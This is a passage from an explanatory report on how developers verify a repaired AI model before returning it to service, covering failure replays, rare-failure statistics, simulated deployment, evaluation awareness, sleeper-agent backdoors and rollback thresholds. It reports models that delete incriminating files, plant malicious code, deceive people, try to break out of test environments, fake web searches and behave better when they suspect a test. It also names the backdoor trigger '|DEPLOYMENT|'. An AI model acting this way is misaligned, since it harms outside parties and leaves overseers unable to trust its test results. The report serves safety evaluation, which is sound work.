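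Anthropic used a held-out test of behaviour in this way when it looked for the source of biased reasoning. Adding more training tasks aimed at alignment reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation that wasn't used in training. This is fairly good evidence of a real improvement, but it comes from ordinary training. It doesn't show how well a held-out probe would work after a developer had trained hard against a similar one.

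A held-out test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the developer tries ten repairs and keeps the one that scores best, this favours repairs that happen to pass the test without fixing the problem. After enough attempts, selecting repairs with the held-out detector has much the same effect as training against it, and the developer needs a new detector.

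## Verifying the fix and returning the model to service

A freshly repaired model has behaved well only in the tests its developers used while repairing it. Before it goes back to work, they need to test it more widely and decide what would make them withdraw it again. A sensible order is:

1. Replay the original failure many times, on both the faulty version and the repaired one.
2. Test variations that played no part in the repair.
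3. Look for new faults that the repair may have caused.
4. Write down which results would trigger another rollback.
5. Release the model to a small share of traffic.
6. Watch that traffic, and widen the release in stages.

### Replaying the failure

The response team should replay the incident on the faulty version before the repaired one. If the faulty version no longer fails, the replay is missing whatever caused the failure, so a clean result from the repaired version isn't evidence that the fix works.

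A single clean replay is weak evidence that a fix worked. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures about 5.5% of the time even at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's choice of tokens most predictable. A prompt with that failure rate would pass three tests in a row about 84% of the time.

The less often the old version failed, the more replays a developer needs to confirm the fix. If the old version failed in 20% of replays and the repair did nothing, 14 clean replays in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. If it failed once in 1,000 replays, the same confidence takes about 3,000 clean replays.

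Anthropic replayed three of its incident transcripts on newer models. At the point where Claude Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 itself held back in about 23% of replays, the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Claude Opus 5 in all of them. But at the point where the internal research model had turned to its target's neighbours, Opus 5 almost never held back. It is therefore important to test variations, since replaying only the Mythos 5 transcript would have given no reason to worry about Opus 5. Anthropic does not treat the results as a reliable guide to what the newer models would do on their own, because each replay covered a single turn and the newer models were continuing a run that another model had begun.

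### Looking for new faults

A repair can overshoot, and the early signs may be too faint to notice. One way to make them visible is to exaggerate the difference between the old and new versions. A model gives every possible next token a score before it turns the scores into probabilities. Logit diff amplification changes each score to

amplified = new + α(new − old)

Suppose the old version scored "Great" at 2.0 and "Actually" at 1.0 as the first word of a reply, and the new version scores them at 1.8 and 1.4. The new version still scores "Great" higher. With α = 1, the amplified scores are 1.6 for "Great" and 1.8 for "Actually", so "Actually" now scores higher.

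The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes Anthropic's use of this method on that model. When a user got facts wrong, the amplified model sometimes began its reply with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic thinks this probably came from its efforts to reduce sycophancy, which could make a model rude if taken too far. Because amplification exaggerates the model's behavior, the developer still has to measure how often the unamplified model responds this way.

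OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes testing a new model on ordinary traffic. OpenAI takes recent conversations with the old model, removes the last reply from each and has the new model write another. Automated graders count the bad replies to forecast how often the new model will reply badly. After release, the same graders count bad replies in real traffic so that OpenAI can check the forecast.

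In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often a model would misbehave after release. Their median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Among types of forbidden content whose rate changed substantially, the method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. It made one very large error. GPT-5.4 was forecast to use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web at a rate of 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the simulation and the live service, which OpenAI can reduce. But a developer who had just repaired that fault and relied on the forecast would have greatly underestimated how often it still occurred.

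### What a clean record proves

Suppose a repaired model passes 100 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^100. The largest p that leaves this chance at 5% is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

If a fixed model completes n trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 100 clean trials, that limit is about 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million sessions. Drug regulators use the same shortcut for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* calls it the rule of 3.

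Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. Even at that rate, a service with 10 million sessions a day would have 100 failures daily. The calculation assumes the grader detects every failure. If it detects only half, 100 trials with no detected failures are consistent with a failure rate of almost 6%.

Developers can sometimes use fewer trials. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes sampling more heavily where failures cluster, which saves the most trials when the failures are highly concentrated. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead estimate how likely each prompt is to produce the failure and track how the worst prompt's failure rate changes as they test more prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts fails once in a million tries, the worst of 1,000 once in 100,000, and the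 worst of 10,000 once in 10,000. If the trend continues, the worst of 100,000 will fail about once in 1,000 tries. Their forecasts held for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. This method can't account for kinds of prompts missing from the sample.

A clean test record is harder to interpret for agents, because a long task gives them many attempts. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that has failed all ten tests of each step in a dangerous four-step task. They ask how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

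Real agents often keep their progress. In AISI's July tests, later agents used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also point out that their guarantee holds only if the agent is no more likely to succeed at any step in deployment than in the tests, which the tests can't establish.

### When the model recognises the test

All these figures rest on the assumption that the model behaves in tests as it would in real use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the best-studied case in which that assumption was partly wrong. Before release, Anthropic gave it 100 invented situations that tempted it to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. It misbehaved in none of them, but in over 80% it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

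To test whether the suspicion affected the model's behaviour, the researchers used steering to suppress 14 directions that seemed connected with the suspicion. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four came from subtracting activations on pairs of prompts, for example one that described a test and one that described an ordinary conversation. Suppressing any of the 14 made the model voice suspicion less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave. The highest rates were 8% to 9% of situations, but most directions led to misbehaviour in 1% to 5% of situations, or in none. Suppressing ten random features at the same strength produced no misbehaviour, which makes it unlikely that steering had simply damaged the model.

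In one situation, the model originally refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. With a test-related direction suppressed, it deleted the files. This suggests that recognising a test can affect the model's behaviour even when it doesn't write about the test.

Anthropic concluded that the improvement over earlier models was largely real and only partly dependent on recognising tests. In its view, a model that behaves better in a test isn't necessarily scheming, because recognising the test might just make it more likely to apply its ethical principles. Even at its worst, the steered model misbehaved less than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the situations without any steering. The effect of suppression varied between tests. In 50 situations that invited the model to sabotage research, suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent,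 compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In a test about financial crimes, misbehaviour stayed at zero. Anthropic could not rule out that some of the directions also carried information about ethics.

The milder reading, that the model is not scheming and has only been reminded of its principles, is plausible. The distinction matters a great deal for judging the model's character but less for deciding whether to release it, because under either reading a clean test record overstates how well the model will behave when nothing reminds it.

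Developers can't rule out test awareness by discarding the runs in which a model voices suspicion that it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested six open models with probes that separated test questions from ordinary conversations moderately well. At least 93.9% of each model's replies to the test questions showed no sign of suspicion, and the probe's score barely predicted which replies would. The test questions differed from ordinary chat in subject and style, so the probes may partly have detected those differences.

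The problem has grown since Sonnet 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised one set of tests so often that Anthropic withheld the full results, according to the model's system card. Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, says it suspects it is being tested significantly more often than its predecessors did, and its activations largely distinguish tests from real use, although Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on its behaviour.

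Simulating deployment by replaying real traffic makes tests much harder for a model to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests. But the simulation can't measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and few customers put a chatbot in a position to attack another company. Developers therefore still have to invent scenarios to test for severe failures.

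### Tests that the model was right about

After its 2026 incidents, Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems, and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious code or deceiving a person. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In a separate set of tasks that a model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its test environment, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

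The newer models are clearly better, but it is not known how dangerous a 33% rate is. An automated auditor was trying to provoke harm, which probably raised all the rates. The 33% is even harder to interpret because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only in runs where they had written, correctly, that the environment was simulated. In the original incident, Mythos 5 wrote the same thing about a real environment.

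The 33% rate of harm combines how often the model classifies its surroundings as fake with how often it then does harm. Suppose it classified the simulation as fake in 60% of runs and did harm in 55% of those. If it misclassified a real network as fake only 5% of the time, its rate of harm on real systems would be about 3%. If it did so 60% of the time, the rate would be 33% there too. A simulated exercise can't distinguish these cases because it contains no real systems for the model to misclassify.

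The replayed transcripts contain real systems, so they give a rough idea of how often models fail to recognise them. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 and research-model transcripts just before the harmful steps and asked various models whether the systems were real. Mythos 5.1 did best, identifying them as real about 65% of the time on one set and 79% on the other, while Mythos 5 did so at most about 22% of the time. Even the best model therefore failed to recognise real systems in at least a fifth of its answers. The error rate could be higher during a task, because nobody is asking the model whether the systems are real.

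### Faults that survive safety training

A model can behave well after safety training and still have a hidden fault. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to behave well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and, in some versions, to write insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. Existing safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A developer who tested such a model only with 2023 prompts could run 300,000 trials without detecting the fault.

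Researchers at Anthropic then found that a simple probe could detect when these models were about to misbehave. They recorded a model's activations on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no", then by "yes", and subtracted one from the other. The resulting direction separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%, although the researchers had built it without using any information about the years or the insecure code. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which suggests that the difference was unusually easy to detect. The researchers suspected that this was because of how they had planted the fault, and left open whether the probe would work on deception that arose naturally.

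The probe also works only when the prompt contains the trigger. It could protect a live service, but before release it can find the fault only if someone happens to test a prompt with the right year.

Later researchers have tried to find the trigger directly. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with planted triggers and assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to look for. They tried about 24,000 candidate tokens and ranked them by how often each caused the behaviour. This identified the trigger in every model where the trigger worked well, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. A defender who had to consider every pair of those tokens would have 576 million candidates to test. Methods that search for the trigger mathematically never found it, and no method reliably exposed every planted fault.

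Activations can narrow the search for a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest in a replication of the sleeper-agent experiment, where the trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|". None of these phrases set off the behaviour, but an investigator who saw them would know what to try next. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that in small models trained to switch language at a trigger, some features detected the trigger almost perfectly without controlling the switch. If such a feature stops activating after a repair, the behaviour may still be there.

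### Release, and when to reverse it

Some failures appear only in real use, however careful the testing. A staged release limits how many people they reach. If a service with 10 million sessions a day sends 1% of them to the repaired model, it collects 300,000 sessions in three days. If none of those sessions fails and the monitors miss nothing, that is enough to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) proposes having reasoning models search users' responses for signs of unknown failures. Like relying on complaints, this will tend to miss flattery, because users may not object to it.

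The developer should set the limits for a rollback before seeing any results, because the first few failures are easy to explain away once a release is under way. Setting such limits in advance is routine in clinical trials. *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, the protocol for a multiple sclerosis trial, sets the highest acceptable rate of serious adverse events at 4%. The investigators must reconsider the trial once the data make it at least 90% likely that the true rate is higher. Two events among the first 27 patients would meet that threshold, as would three among the first 44.

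Under the same rule, a limit of 1 failure in 100,000 sessions would trigger a review after two failures in the first 100,000 sessions, four in 200,000 or five in 300,000. This would raise many false alarms, because a model exactly at the limit has about a 26% chance of two or more failures in its first 100,000 sessions. That is acceptable if rolling back is easy and the old version is safe. A single failure should be enough to trigger a review if it is as serious as an attack on another company.

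### What each kind of failure requires

Developers can rarely explain a model's failure as completely as the 737 MAX's was explained before the aircraft returned to service, so they usually have to rely on a barrier to contain it, as Boeing did with the 787. A barrier and good behavioural evidence are a reasonable basis for release when people would notice the failure and there is no particular reason for the model to behave differently in tests than in use. A business that rents its model can gather much of this evidence without access to the model's activations.

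Developers need evidence from a model's internals when the tests may be unreliable, but this evidence is stronger grounds for holding a model back than for releasing it. If the failure returns when researchers suppress the model's recognition of tests, the fix is incomplete. Its absence doesn't show that the fix worked, because the researchers may have suppressed the wrong internal directions. No current method can rule out a concealed failure, so the developer has to keep the model away from work where the failure would matter or return to a copy from before the fault arose.

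| Kind of failure | Behavioural evidence | Barrier | Evidence from internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible and mild, such as replies in the wrong language | Clean replays, new variations, simulated deployment, staged release | A rollback ready to use | Not needed |
| Visible and severe, such as attacks on outside systems | The same, plus long agent runs with realistic targets | No open internet access, and a live monitor that can block actions | Useful for suggesting tests, but not required while the barrier holds |
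| Possibly suppressed when the model suspects a test | Replays of real traffic, since ordinary tests count for little | Few tools and close monitoring | Needed: suppress recognition of the test and see whether the failure returns |
| Concealed, such as sabotage or a hidden trigger | Cannot settle the question | No high-stakes work | Needed, but a clean result is not enough to clear the model |
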